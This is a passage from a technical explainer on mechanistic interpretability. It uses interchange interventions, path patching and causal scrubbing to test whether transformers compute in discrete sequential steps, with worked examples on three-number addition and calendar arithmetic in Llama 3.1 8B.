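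The main model in the experiment, Pythia-160M, has 12 layers. That is enough for the seven rounds of a tree over 100 operations but not for the 99 rounds of a loop, which makes the absence of a loop less surprising. The experiment shows what networks do when a loop can't fit. GPT-2 small has enough layers to add three numbers by either procedure, so the number of layers gives no reason to expect one over the other.

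For long inputs, extra layers help far more than extra width. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, trained transformers to track even permutations of five objects, and recorded the longest sequence on which each size of network stayed at least 95% accurate. The results fit two lines, with $d$ for the number of layers, $w$ for the width and $n$ for that length:

$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8, \qquad n = 7.2 \log_2 w - 41.7 .$$

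Adding about five layers doubles the length, while doubling the width adds only seven operations. By these fits, going from 6 to 24 layers at a width of 512 increases the length from about 23 to 310 operations, and raising the width from 128 to 1,024 at six layers increases it from about 9 to 30. The slope of 4.8 layers per doubling is close to the 4 layers per doubling in a construction that Merrill and Sabharwal prove correct, which suggests that the networks learned something similarly efficient.

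Networks may also track less than the full state. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained four-layer transformers on the 12 even permutations of four objects. Late in the sequence, one network identified the correct class of four permutations 99.96% of the time but the exact permutation only 24.98% of the time, about what random guessing within the class would give. Across 28 runs on seven such tasks, shuffling the earlier inputs hardly changed the predictions. The class depends only on which operations occur and how often, so a network can compute it without keeping them in order. An algorithm whose variable is the full running state would not describe this network, but one whose variable is the class could.

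Recurrent networks, whose architecture is a loop, behaved differently and fit the step-by-step picture well. Zhang and Li studied six at a stage of training when the networks could narrow the state to one of 20 classes. When the researchers copied a few directions of the internal state from one sequence into another, later predictions followed the copied class, updated by the remaining inputs, in 90.0% to 99.9% of cases.

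Instead of maintaining a state, transformers can often look back at the input and retrieve the relevant text. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) attributes much of their success to this. A transformer can also split a state across several positions and update each component at a different time, in which case no single vector represents the whole state.

### Searching a graph from every vertex

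Someone looking for a route through a network of one-way streets would probably follow one street after another from the start, turning back at dead ends. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on an abstract version of this problem. The network receives a directed graph without cycles, a start vertex and a goal vertex, and must name the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal.

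One hypothesis is that the network searches from every vertex at once. The vector for each vertex records a set of vertices reachable from it. In each layer, attention copies the set belonging to one of the farthest vertices reached so far, and the network merges the two sets. On a chain from vertex 1 to vertex 9, moving one vertex at a time takes eight moves. If each vertex's set starts with its direct neighbor, merging extends the reach from one move to two, four and then eight, so three rounds are enough. The network would also compute reachable sets for vertices that are irrelevant to the route.

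Without assuming this algorithm in advance, the researchers changed attention weights one at a time to find the ones that affected the answer. They then altered parts of the input to see what information each of those weights depended on, and linked these operations from layer to layer to diagram the computation for each input. Almost all the diagrams for trained networks contained an unbroken chain of merges along the path, while those for an untrained network did not.

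The merges were often smaller than they could have been. Saparov and colleagues point out that the network had more layers than it needed, so training did not require it to double the sets every time. A causal model with exact doubling in each layer would therefore describe the right kind of operation but overstate how fast the sets grow. The method also had limits. With eight layers, fewer training runs succeeded as the graphs grew, and larger models trained on graphs of a fixed size did no better.

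Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, combine parallel merging with a sequential search. Their transformer outputs the vertices it visits one at a time, including the backtracking, and looks ahead within each pass. They prove that $k$ layers, for $k \ge 3$, can look ahead $1 + 2^{k-3}$ moves, which is 9 for six layers and 129 for ten. Whether the search proceeds in steps therefore depends on whether a researcher examines it across tokens, where it is sequential, or across layers, where it is parallel.

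### Parallel and graded are different properties

The tree is parallel, but all its values are discrete. It finishes each composition before using the result, and it groups the operations the same way for every input. It therefore satisfies most of the assumptions behind the step-by-step picture. A test of the loop would fail on a network that uses the tree only because the loop has the wrong variables. A researcher could write the tree as a causal model and test that instead.

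A computation can also be graded and still proceed in order. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) read out the most likely next token at each layer of several language models. In early layers, these were mostly common words, whatever the context, and later layers gradually replaced them with words that fit. Each layer refines the prediction left by the one before. *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (2026) tested networks on a task where the correct values are themselves continuous, tracking a point on a sphere through a series of rotations whose order affects the result. More layers brought the estimate closer to the correct point, although the gains leveled off after six layers in two of the architectures.

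| | Discrete values | Graded values |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | a loop that composes one shuffle at a time | a prediction that each layer refines |
| In parallel | a tree of exact compositions | several estimates that grow together over many layers |

Evidence against the top-left cell doesn't show which of the other cells is right. If a network fails a test of the loop, it may use different discrete variables or none at all.

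### When some depth is unavoidable

If one result depends on another, a network can't always compute both at once. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that one transformer layer cannot efficiently compose two functions, and another that $L$ layers of a GPT-style model cannot efficiently compose $L$ functions for any fixed $L$. This limit also applies to the tree, since its rounds must still happen in order.

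Even highly parallel problems appear to need a number of layers that grows with the input. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford and colleagues (2024) show that a constant number of attention layers can do about as much as a constant number of rounds of message-passing among many computers. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) uses this correspondence to show that, for problems such as deciding whether a graph is connected, depth must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length, unless the network is extremely wide or receives a vast number of blank tokens. The proof relies on an unproved but widely used conjecture about how many rounds such a system of computers needs to tell one large cycle from two smaller ones.

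Researchers know of no comparable shortcut for some problems, such as evaluating a logic circuit, where each gate's output depends on the outputs of earlier gates. Merrill and Sabharwal note that transformers of logarithmic depth cannot solve this problem in general unless every problem solvable in polynomial time has a fast parallel solution, which most computer scientists doubt.

The same reasoning applies on a small scale to a question such as "what is the capital of the country where X was born?" If a network uses the country to look up the capital, it must find the country first. It doesn't necessarily use more layers for longer chains, and *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found no such increase with the complexity of the input. A network that has learned a direct association between the person and the capital can answer without finding the country.

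## Which test results would show that the assumption is false?

Each of the five assumptions predicts what should happen when a researcher overwrites part of a network's internal state. In the running example, the base is 2+3+4 and the source is 8+6+1. The two-line algorithm predicts that replacing the base's value of P with the source's changes the output from 9 to 18. A swap can fail for reasons unrelated to steps, such as a poorly fitted alignment, so these predictions apply when the researcher has found the best available place for P in the network.

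### Looking for a bypass

If X and Y affect the output only through P, changing them while P stays fixed should have no effect. A researcher can test this by running the network on 8+6+4 and overwriting the place for P with its state from a run on 2+3+4. Z is 4 in both inputs because, in the algorithm, Z affects the output without passing through P. The algorithm predicts 5 + 4 = 9. If the network outputs 11, some of the change in X and Y has reached the output without passing through P.

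In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues relate such tests to mediation analysis, a statistical method for dividing an effect among the routes that produce it. The total effect of changing 2+3 to 8+6 is 18 − 9 = 9. The indirect effect, which passes through P, is the amount that restoring P removes, which is 18 − 11 = 7. P mediates the effect completely only if the two are equal. Here they differ by 2, so 2/9 of the effect (about 22%) bypasses P.

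This is an ordinary interchange intervention, with 8+6+4 as the base and 2+3+4 as the source. But IIA would count outputs of 11 and 17 as equal failures, although 17 would mean that almost nothing passes through P.

On yes-or-no tasks, IIA can miss a bypass altogether. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example of a network that computes "p and q" with two hidden neurons:

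$$h_1 = 0.45\,p + 0.05\,q, \qquad h_2 = 0.05\,p + 0.50\,q .$$

The network answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1. If we treat $h_1$ as storing p and $h_2$ as storing q, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 81.25%. When p changes while $h_1$ stays fixed, the sum still moves by 0.05, which is 10% of p's total effect. A single training update, designed to make swaps succeed, raised IIA to 100%. It left both weights of 0.05 unchanged but strengthened the others enough to put every swapped state on the correct side of the threshold. About 9% of p's effect still bypasses $h_1$.

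### Finding the route with path patching

A bypass test measures how much of an effect avoids P, but it doesn't identify the route. Path patching identifies the route by changing only the information that travels along one connection. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced the technique to study GPT-2 small. The researcher picks a sender, such as one attention head (a unit within an attention layer), and a later receiver. The researcher runs the network on the original input, but replaces the sender's output with its output from a changed input and holds the other attention heads at their original outputs. The researcher records the receiver's resulting state, then runs the network on the original input again and overwrites only the receiver with that state. Any change in the network's output must then come from information that traveled from the sender to the receiver without passing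 through another attention head.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend this to hypotheses about any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their result to the residual stream. Its output is

$$y = x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big) .$$

The input appears four times, once for each path to the output. Giving each appearance its own label makes it possible to change one path at a time:

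$$y = x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big) .$$

The researcher feeds the original input into the paths that matter under the hypothesis and a different input into all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output stays the same. Each layer that a path can either go through or skip doubles the number of paths, so a network with 12 such layers has 4,096 paths even at a single token position.

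To score a hypothesis $H$, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare the average change in output that remains with the change from replacing the input everywhere. With $\delta$ as a measure of the difference between two outputs, the proportion explained is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(N(x),\, N_H(x, x')\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(N(x),\, N(x')\big)\big]} .$$

$N_H(x, x')$ is the output when the important paths receive the original input $x$ and the remaining paths receive the other input $x'$. In the addition example, a bypass moves the output by 2 and the total effect is 9, so the score is 1 − 2/9, or about 78%.

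Researchers tested a popular two-step account of induction, in which a network continues a sequence it has seen before. After reading "Nathan" and later another "N", it predicts "athan". In this account, a head in the first layer records, at the position of "athan", that "N" came before it. A head in the second layer then searches for that record and copies "athan". In a two-layer transformer without MLPs, the paths in this account explained only 28.2% of the effect of the induction heads. Adding routes through other first-layer heads at the same position raised this to 48.6%. Letting the network match up to three recent tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. Adding paths for one head's separate tendency to repeat earlier words, whatever came before them, raised it to 73.5% in the final version. The two steps were real, but most of the effect depended on routes that the original account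 left out.

A low score is stronger evidence against a hypothesis than a high score is for it. Suppose five identical units take a majority vote and the hypothesis includes only three of them. Those three always decide the result, so the score is 100% even though the hypothesis omits two working units. A good average can also hide large failures on a few inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that the network may use a different mechanism for those inputs.

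### Causal scrubbing

Path patching tests where information travels, but not what it represents. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a method that tests where information travels and what it represents. If the algorithm assigns the same value of a variable to two inputs, the network's states for that variable should be interchangeable. For 2+3+4, a researcher could take the state at P's place from 1+4+9, where P is also 5, and the state at Z's place from 7+10+4, where Z is also 4. The researcher would take everything irrelevant to the algorithm from random inputs.

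The method then applies the same rule to earlier steps. When it computes P for 1+4+9, it can take the part that represents X from any other input where X is 1, and the part that represents Y from any input where Y is 4. After these replacements, the output should still be 9. It may change if P's place also carries information about X that later layers use, or if part of the effect bypasses P. Causal scrubbing therefore tests whether the output stays the same, unlike an interchange intervention, which tests whether it changes in a particular way.

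Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The test of its most detailed hypothesis combined up to 51 inputs in one run and preserved 72% of the network's performance, on a scale where randomly shuffled labels give 0%. Two less detailed versions preserved 88% and 84%. For induction, a simple hypothesis preserved 35%, and one with additional routes preserved 86%. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that these negative results led the group to abandon interpretability research within months.

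The method is poorly suited to testing graded variables because it swaps states only between inputs with exactly equal values, even if the variable is continuous and the inputs nearly agree on it. Redwood Research experimented with a more general version in which a hypothesis gives probabilities for different swaps, but it had not decided how to combine two such hypotheses. A hypothesis that treats the whole input as one variable always passes, because it allows no swaps between different inputs. The test is therefore informative only for hypotheses that discard some information.

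### Swapping part of the way

To test for discrete values, a researcher can move P only a fraction of the way from the base to the source. In the formula for DAS, this means multiplying the change by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$h' = h_b + \alpha\, R^{\top}\big(R\,h_s - R\,h_b\big) .$$

At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha = 1$ the swap is complete. If later layers respond only to definite values, small values of $\alpha$ should have no effect, and the output should jump at some point as $\alpha$ increases. If they respond to graded values, the output should change steadily. When the network stores whole numbers in order along a line, a discrete response may look like a staircase, with short plateaus at 10, 11 and so on between 9 and 18.

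The network's top answer is a poor measure for this test because it is always a single token, so it can only change abruptly. Suppose the network's score for 18 minus its score for 9 rises in a straight line from −8 to 8. The top answer still switches abruptly at $\alpha = 0.5$. The probability of 18, considering only those two answers, rises from 2% to 98% between about $\alpha = 0.26$ and $\alpha = 0.74$. The researcher should therefore plot the difference in scores.

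*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) used a related method on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It moved the last token's vector after the first layer from one prompt's state toward another's, using 50 values of the interpolation coefficient $\alpha$. For prompts with different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output barely changed at first, jumped, then leveled off. For similar prompts, which ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed almost linearly. The change was also almost linear in models with random weights, and the jumps became sharper with training.

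Janiak and colleagues moved the whole vector, so their results don't show whether any one variable is discrete. Even if an experiment moved only the right directions for P, neither a jump nor a gradual change in the output would be decisive on its own. The output would still jump if P were continuous but later processing rounded it. If P is a whole number on every ordinary input and later layers simply add it to Z, a half-swap creates a value of 9.5, and the output changes gradually.

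The researcher also has to measure P on ordinary inputs. If P is discrete, the seven ways to make 14 from two numbers between 1 and 10 should give nearly the same reading. If the readings for 14 overlap those for 13 and 15, and the output changes with these differences, the assumption of discrete values is false.

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) shifted a model's representation of the philosopher Karl Popper along a direction associated with birth years. As they increased the shift, the model's answer for Popper's birth year moved from 1902 to 1929, 1932 and 1941. In the other direction, it went to 1887 and 1882, then jumped to 1619 and later returned to 1888. The edit clearly had effects of different sizes, but the answers did not change evenly with the size of the shift.

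Researchers can also test a positive prediction of a graded hypothesis. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, studied how strongly a verb favors "I gave a book to her" over "I gave her a book", a bias between 0 and 1. They took vectors from a model reading sentences with a given verb and structure, then added them to the model's state in new sentences. This made the same structure more likely, by an amount that varied with the verb's bias. When they edited each bias $b$ to $1-b$, the relationship reversed. When they set every bias to the same extreme, the differences between verbs largely disappeared. A variable with only two values, or one that the model never used, would not explain this pattern.

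A test of this assumption should measure the model's output as well as a probe's reading. Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for a count of the sentences since a document last switched between English and German. Shifting the internal state all the way toward another count produced the expected probe reading in 94.2% of cases, and shifting it halfway changed the reading in 47.6%. But they tested only one change of count on the output, and it did not consistently shift the models' preference for English or German. The probe readings alone therefore can't show whether later layers treat the count as discrete or graded.

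### Two copies of the same sum

Suppose a network adds X and Y in two separate places, averages the two results, and then adds Z. If a researcher swaps only one copy, the output is

$$\frac{5 + 14}{2} + 4 = 13.5 .$$

This value is neither the original 9 nor the predicted 18. The language model has to output a whole number, so it might answer 13 or 14, or split its probability between them. IIA counts all of these as failures, just as it would if the place had no effect on the output.

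The same happens over all million pairs. The average of the two copies equals the source's P only if base and source have the same P, so IIA stays at the 6.7% floor even though the place accounts for half of the effect. If the network rounds halves up, IIA still rises to only 13.3%.

A better measure for this case is the share of the predicted change that actually occurs:

$$s = \frac{O_{\text{swap}} - O_{\text{base}}}{O_{\text{predicted}} - O_{\text{base}}} .$$

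To calculate $O_{\text{swap}}$, the researcher averages the numbers the network might answer, weighted by their probabilities. Swapping one copy of P gives $s = (13.5 - 9)/(18 - 9) = 0.5$, while swapping an unused place gives 0 and swapping the only copy gives 1. This measure works only for numerical outputs, but there are others. Geiger and colleagues treat IIA as one of several ways to measure the similarity between an algorithm and a network, along with differences in the probabilities of answers.

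An answer of 13.5 contradicts the assumption that P is stored in one place, but it doesn't show that P is graded, because each copy holds a whole number. A half-strength swap of a single graded P would produce the same answer. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher can fully swap several places at once. With two averaged copies, swapping both gives 18. With three copies and a majority vote, swapping one has no effect, but swapping any two gives 18.

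### Curves across layers

The assumptions of one place and completion before use also predict how IIA changes from layer to layer. Suppose a network adds X and Y in layer 6, writes the sum at the second plus sign, and adds Z in layer 9. Through layer 5, X and Y are still separate, so a researcher can swap either one alone. From layer 6 on, any swap that changes the contribution of X also changes that of Y. At layer 6, IIA for X alone and for Y alone should therefore drop from 1 to about 0.1, the chance level for a single number, while IIA for X + Y at the second plus sign should rise from the floor to 1. After the network adds Z in layer 9, IIA for X + Y and for Z should also fall.

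The rise appears only if the researcher restricts the search to the right position. If the search covers all positions, X + Y can score 1 from the first layer, because swapping X and Y together has the same effect as swapping their sum. This is why Pîslar and colleagues found an IIA of 1 for the total at every layer of GPT-2 small, including layers where the network had not added anything yet. When the search covers all positions, only drops in the score are informative.

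Overlapping plateaus in the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) curves are evidence against a completed step. If IIA at the second plus sign is high for X alone, Y alone and X + Y over the same several layers, the representation there contains X and Y separately as well as their sum. A slow fall in one curve as the next rises suggests that the network combines the numbers gradually.

The researcher can also test more directly whether the network finishes computing P before using it. To do this, the researcher finds the first layer where the computation of the output uses P and holds the value in P's place constant from there on. If P is finished by then, the output doesn't change. In the earlier example, where the estimate of P for 8+6+4 grows from 9 to 14, this freezes P at 9, so the output stays at 13 instead of reaching 18.

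### When sharp steps average to a ramp

A smooth curve may come from averaging many inputs that each have a sharp step. Suppose the network finishes P in a single layer for each input, and that layer is equally likely to be any from 5 to 10. Suppose also that base and source always finish in the same layer. A swap at layer 7 then produces the full predicted change for inputs that finish at layer 5, 6 or 7 and no change for the others, so the average share of the predicted change is 3/6, or 50%.

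In a second network, every input computes P gradually, completing one-sixth in layer 5, two-sixths by layer 6, and so on. A swap at layer 7 replaces half of P, and the later layers add the other half from the base. The average share is again 50%, and the two networks agree at every other layer:

| Layer | Average share of predicted change, both networks | IIA, sharp steps | IIA, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
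| 4 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| 5 | 17% | 22% | 7% |
| 6 | 33% | 38% | 7% |
| 7 | 50% | 53% | 7% |
| 8 | 67% | 69% | 20% |
| 9 | 83% | 84% | 33% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The IIA columns are calculated on the assumption that the network rounds its answer to the nearest whole number and that exact halves count as failures. In early layers, the gradual network then matches the prediction only when base and source have nearly equal values of P, so its IIA stays low until the late layers. On IIA alone, this gradual computation looks almost like a sudden step at layer 10, and the sharp steps look gradual.

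Results for individual inputs distinguish the two networks. Suppose the base is 2+3+4, the source is 8+6+1, and the swap is at layer 7. The first network answers either 9 or 18, depending on where it finishes P for that pair, while the second gives an expected value of 13.5. Over many pairs, half the shares in the first network are 0 and half are 1, while every share in the second is 0.5. The researcher should also check the probabilities behind each 0.5, because a network that splits its probability evenly between 9 and 18 has the same expected value as one that answers near 13.5.

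The same information can be expressed as a width, the number of layers over which a single pair goes from 10% to 90% of the predicted change. In the first network the whole change happens from one layer to the next, while in the second it takes about five layers. Janiak and colleagues did something similar with partial swaps. An average of curves that jump at different values of $\alpha$ looks smoother than the individual curves, so they also measured each curve's steepest slope and reported the median.

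The timing of a computation varies between inputs. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty (2021)* found that a network's prediction settled at a later layer for images that looked more difficult. Pîslar and colleagues concluded from intermediate IIA values that GPT-2 small was in different states for different inputs at the same layer. That explanation is reasonable, but IIA values are averages over inputs, and they alone don't exclude a graded computation shared by all inputs.

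### Testing the order

If the output depends on an intermediate variable P, the network can't finish computing the output before P is available. A later variable that is usable at an earlier layer than the one it supposedly depends on would be evidence against the assumption of sequential steps. A variable is usable at a layer if swapping its value there changes the network's answer as the hypothesized algorithm predicts.

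A linear probe can read the later variable first even when the network hasn't computed it, so this result alone does not show that the assumption is false. If a layer contains X, Y and Z separately, the probe can add them itself. An interchange intervention has a similar problem, because swapping all three numbers has the same effect as swapping their total. To show that the total exists at some layer, the researcher must also replace the separate information about X, Y and Z and find that the answer stays the same. If the total passes this test at layer 5 and P becomes usable only at layer 8, the network did not compute the total from P on that input.

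*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) gives an example of this difference in a model that writes out its reasoning. Swapping the model's full internal state could change which candidate answer it mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of swapped cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. In another experiment, the researchers tried to steer the model toward a different answer along a direction found by a probe. They first tested this method at the point where the model gives its answer, and it changed none of 400 answers. They therefore drew no conclusion from the experiment, since a failed intervention is evidence about timing only if the same method can change the output somewhere.

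The steps must also come in the same order for every input. Suppose the network makes the exception described earlier and adds Y and Z first when they make 10, as they do in 9% of inputs. If a swap of X + Y works only when neither the base nor the source is an exception, it works in $0.91^2$, or about 83%, of pairs. Chance matches raise IIA to about 0.84. A researcher could easily mistake this for a slightly noisy version of the two-line algorithm, although the network consistently uses a different intermediate variable for 90 of the 1,000 inputs.

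Testing those 90 inputs separately would show the second order, since IIA would be near the floor for X + Y and 1 for Y + Z. A researcher can find the exception without guessing it in advance. In their 2021 paper, Geiger, Lu and colleagues linked two inputs if swaps between them succeeded in both directions, then looked for groups in which every input was linked to every other. In this example, testing X + Y would produce one large group of 910 inputs, and testing Y + Z would produce another of 90.

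These are the main predictions for the addition task and the outcomes that would contradict them:

| Assumption | Test | Prediction | Contrary outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few variables | Change X and Y while holding P fixed | The output stays the same | The output moves |
| Discrete values | Swap P by increasing fractions, and measure P on ordinary inputs | Plateaus and jumps; tight clusters of values | A steady slide; overlapping values that affect the output |
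| One place | Swap P fully in one place | The whole predicted change | Part of the change, or none until several places are swapped together |
| Completion before use | Freeze P when the network first uses it, and plot single inputs by layer | The output stays the same; one curve falls where the next rises | The output changes; curves overlap or form long ramps |
| Same order for every input | Find when P and the total become usable for each input | P is usable first, and is always X + Y | The total is usable first, or some inputs use another partial sum |

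## Do networks finish one step before starting the next?

Interchange interventions have given different results in three language models. In GPT-2 small, the change from separate numbers to a finished total is spread over about six layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, most of a similar change happens in a single MLP. In Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, variables with only two values fit well, but the measurements are too widely spaced to show how quickly the network computes them.

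### Seven hypotheses about one sum

Pîslar and colleagues tested seven causal models on GPT-2 small after fine-tuning it to add three numbers. Each model has one intermediate variable P and always gives the right answer:

| P | Output | What it implies about a layer where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| X | P + Y + Z | X is still separate |
| Y | X + P + Z | Y is still separate |
| Z | X + Y + P | Z is still separate |
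| X + Y | P + Z | Z is not yet mixed with the other two |
| Y + Z | X + P | X is not yet mixed with the other two |
| X + Z | P + Y | Y is not yet mixed with the other two |
| X + Y + Z | P | nothing |

The last one is the trivial model, which specifies only that the input determines the output. For each of the others, the researchers trained DAS separately at every layer, on 256,000 pairs of inputs. At each layer, the search could use up to 256 directions in the stream, which consists of 4,608 numbers.

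Through layer 4, DAS could swap X, Y and Z individually, so the network had not yet added anything. By layer 11, only the trivial model still fit. The change between these layers was gradual. The six other models all had intermediate scores there, with X + Y and Z scoring higher than the rest.

These two high scores are largely the same result. Moving X + Y from a source into a base gives the source's X and Y with the base's Z, and so does moving Z from the base into the source. If DAS could use any number of directions, a swap that worked for X + Y would also give a working swap for Z. The results from the middle layers show that Z stays separable from the other two numbers for longer than X or Y does.

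Pîslar and colleagues think this is probably because GPT-2's attention cannot use later positions. Before Z, X and Y are the only pair the network can add. From Z onward, no pair has an advantage. The explanation is plausible, but a search over all positions at once can't confirm it, because such a search doesn't show where the network adds X and Y.

### Different states or unfinished sums?

The scores between layers 4 and 11 rule out one simple account, in which the network switches at the same layers for every input, from three separate numbers to X + Y and Z, and then to the total. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the network represents different quantities for different inputs at the same layer. It might already have the total for one input while still holding X + Y and Z separately for another.

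The evidence comes mainly from layer 7, in tests that combined several causal models by assigning each input to one of them. A combination could cover more inputs than any single model when the tests required an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of at least 0.9, but not when they required only 0.8. We would expect this result if the network treats some groups of inputs differently, but sums it hasn't finished computing can produce similar groups.

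The reason is that every swap either passes or fails. Suppose that at layer 7 the network has begun to mix Z into X + Y, to the same extent for every input, so that each swap of X + Y replaces a tenth of the base's Z with a tenth of the source's. With the base 2+3+4 and the source 8+6+1, the result is

$$14 + 0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 1 = 17.7 ,$$

which rounds to the predicted 18. With the source 8+6+10 it is 18.6, which rounds to 19 and counts as a failure. In general, a swap passes if the two values of Z differ by no more than 4, which is true of 70% of pairs.

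The 500 inputs with Z from 1 to 5 would all pass when swapped with each other, and so would the 500 with Z from 6 to 10. A researcher would find two groups, each with an IIA of 1, even though every input is in the same state. The published scores therefore don't rule out graded sums within a single input.

The wrong answers could help distinguish the two explanations. In this example, every failure misses by one. If the network had instead already computed the total for some inputs, a failed swap of 8+6+1 into 2+3+4 would tend to leave the answer at 9 or change it to 15, the totals of the two inputs.

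An intermediate score may also mean that the researcher has the wrong variable. Li and colleagues found this in a GPT-2 small model they trained on "(a and b) or c". At one position in layer 7, swapping what they took to be the final answer gave an IIA of about 0.78. When they grouped the inputs by which swaps succeeded, the groups differed in whether "a and b" was true. When it is false, the answer is c, so on those inputs a position that stores only c looks the same as one that stores the answer.

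If a, b and c are each true half the time, a location that held exactly c would score 0.81 in this test, close to the observed 0.78. DAS found a separate location for "a and b" at a later position, with a nearly perfect score. This network did compute the intermediate results of the written formula, and the score of 0.78 came from testing the wrong variable.

### One MLP in Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild* tested Llama 3.1 8B, without fine-tuning, on questions like "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and ordinary sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. Llama answered 97% of the sums correctly and between 65% and 71% of the other questions, where the number to add could be as large as two full cycles. The researchers trained DAS only on questions that Llama answered correctly.

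They looked for three variables: the starting point (August), the offset (six) and the answer (February). Unlike the search in GPT-2 small, theirs covered only the last token position, and used at most 16 of 4,096 directions. In each layer, they measured after attention and again after the MLP.

The change came at layer 18. Just before its MLP, they could swap the starting point or the offset separately, and just after it they could swap the answer:

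| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The paper describes the scores before the MLP as over 95% for the three calendar and clock tasks, though two of the six are slightly below that. After the MLP, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points. This is close to the pattern a completed step should produce.

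The clean before-and-after pattern holds for months, weekdays and hours, but only partly for ordinary addition, the task that most resembles the one in GPT-2 small. The two numbers being added were only about 62% to 64% separable before the MLP, and the researchers suggest that the network had already partly combined them. The limit of 16 directions may also have lowered these scores, since the largest number of directions they tried usually gave the best result.

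### From August to fourteen to February

A model could answer the month question by moving six places around a circle of months. Llama does represent months in a circle at the position of the month's name. At the last position, however, the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the MLP that combines the inputs. They proposed that Llama converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only later turns 14 into February:

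$$P = \text{offset} + \text{month number}, \qquad O = P \bmod 12 .$$

If networks finish one step before starting the next, a sum computed in one task should work in another. The researchers copied part of the internal state for "6+8=" into a question about months, using only the directions that DAS had found for the two tasks. If the sum carried over, Llama would answer "February" whatever the question had been. Such swaps produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in each of the three calendar and clock tasks. For months, they succeeded about as often as Llama answers month questions correctly on its own.

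Copying states in the other direction, from month questions into addition problems, revealed the intermediate sum. The state for "six months after August" raised the probability of 14 (8 + 6). Questions that shared the answer September but had different sums, 9 and 21, led to different numbers. Llama gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, if answers too large by exactly 100 are counted as matches, and it never answered with a month.

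Llama's mistakes also suggest two separate operations. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when the sum was larger and had to wrap around to the next year. For questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the swap still produced the correct sum (here 30) 63% of the time, so in many of these cases Llama added correctly but failed to convert the sum to the right month.

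The account is weaker for weekdays. The results of the swaps fit it only if Monday counted as 5 instead of 1, a numbering the researchers adopted after seeing the results and could not fully explain. They also did not examine how later layers convert the sum into a month, so the evidence doesn't show whether that conversion is as abrupt as the addition.

### Many small sums inside one step

At the scale of whole layers, the MLP in layer 18 performs a single addition. Each of its neurons adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. To find the neurons responsible for the addition, the researchers selected the 28 (about 0.2% of the MLP's neurons) whose vectors overlapped most with the directions that DAS had found for the result of an addition.

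The 28 neurons form separate clusters, and each cluster deals with the sum only up to a certain period: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A cluster with period 10, for example, gives the same result for 4, 14 and 24. One can picture each period $T$ as a circle on which the number $n$ has the position

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\; \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right) .$$

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a less technical account by the same research group, works through 6 + 8. With period 2, the remainders give 0 + 0 = 0. With period 5 they give 1 + 3 = 4, and with period 10 they give 6 + 8 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 4. The clusters compute these results in parallel.

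Within a cluster, no single neuron has to know the answer. The neurons' vectors add up to one that points to the right place on the circle. Each neuron's activity is the product of two quantities that it computes from the residual stream. In 17 of the 28 neurons, on the hours task, one quantity depends mainly on the starting point and the other mainly on the offset. The researchers suggest that multiplication lets the network combine the two inputs. Products of this kind are what one needs to add positions on a circle, as the standard formula shows:

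$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b .$$

The circles carry overlapping information. If the position on the period-10 circle is exact, the circles for 2 and 5 add nothing, since a number that ends in 4 must be even and leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. The circles with shorter periods are useful because positions on those with longer periods are imprecise. On a circle with period 100, 14 is very close to 13 and 15, but on a circle with period 2 it is directly opposite both. When the researchers switched off only the two neurons with period 2, Llama gave more probability to neighboring answers with the wrong parity. The overlap also fits the answers that were too large by 100. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle.

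To measure how much the 28 neurons matter, the researchers set them to zero, then did the same to all the other neurons in that MLP instead. The figures for weekdays, months and hours cover offsets of up to one full cycle:

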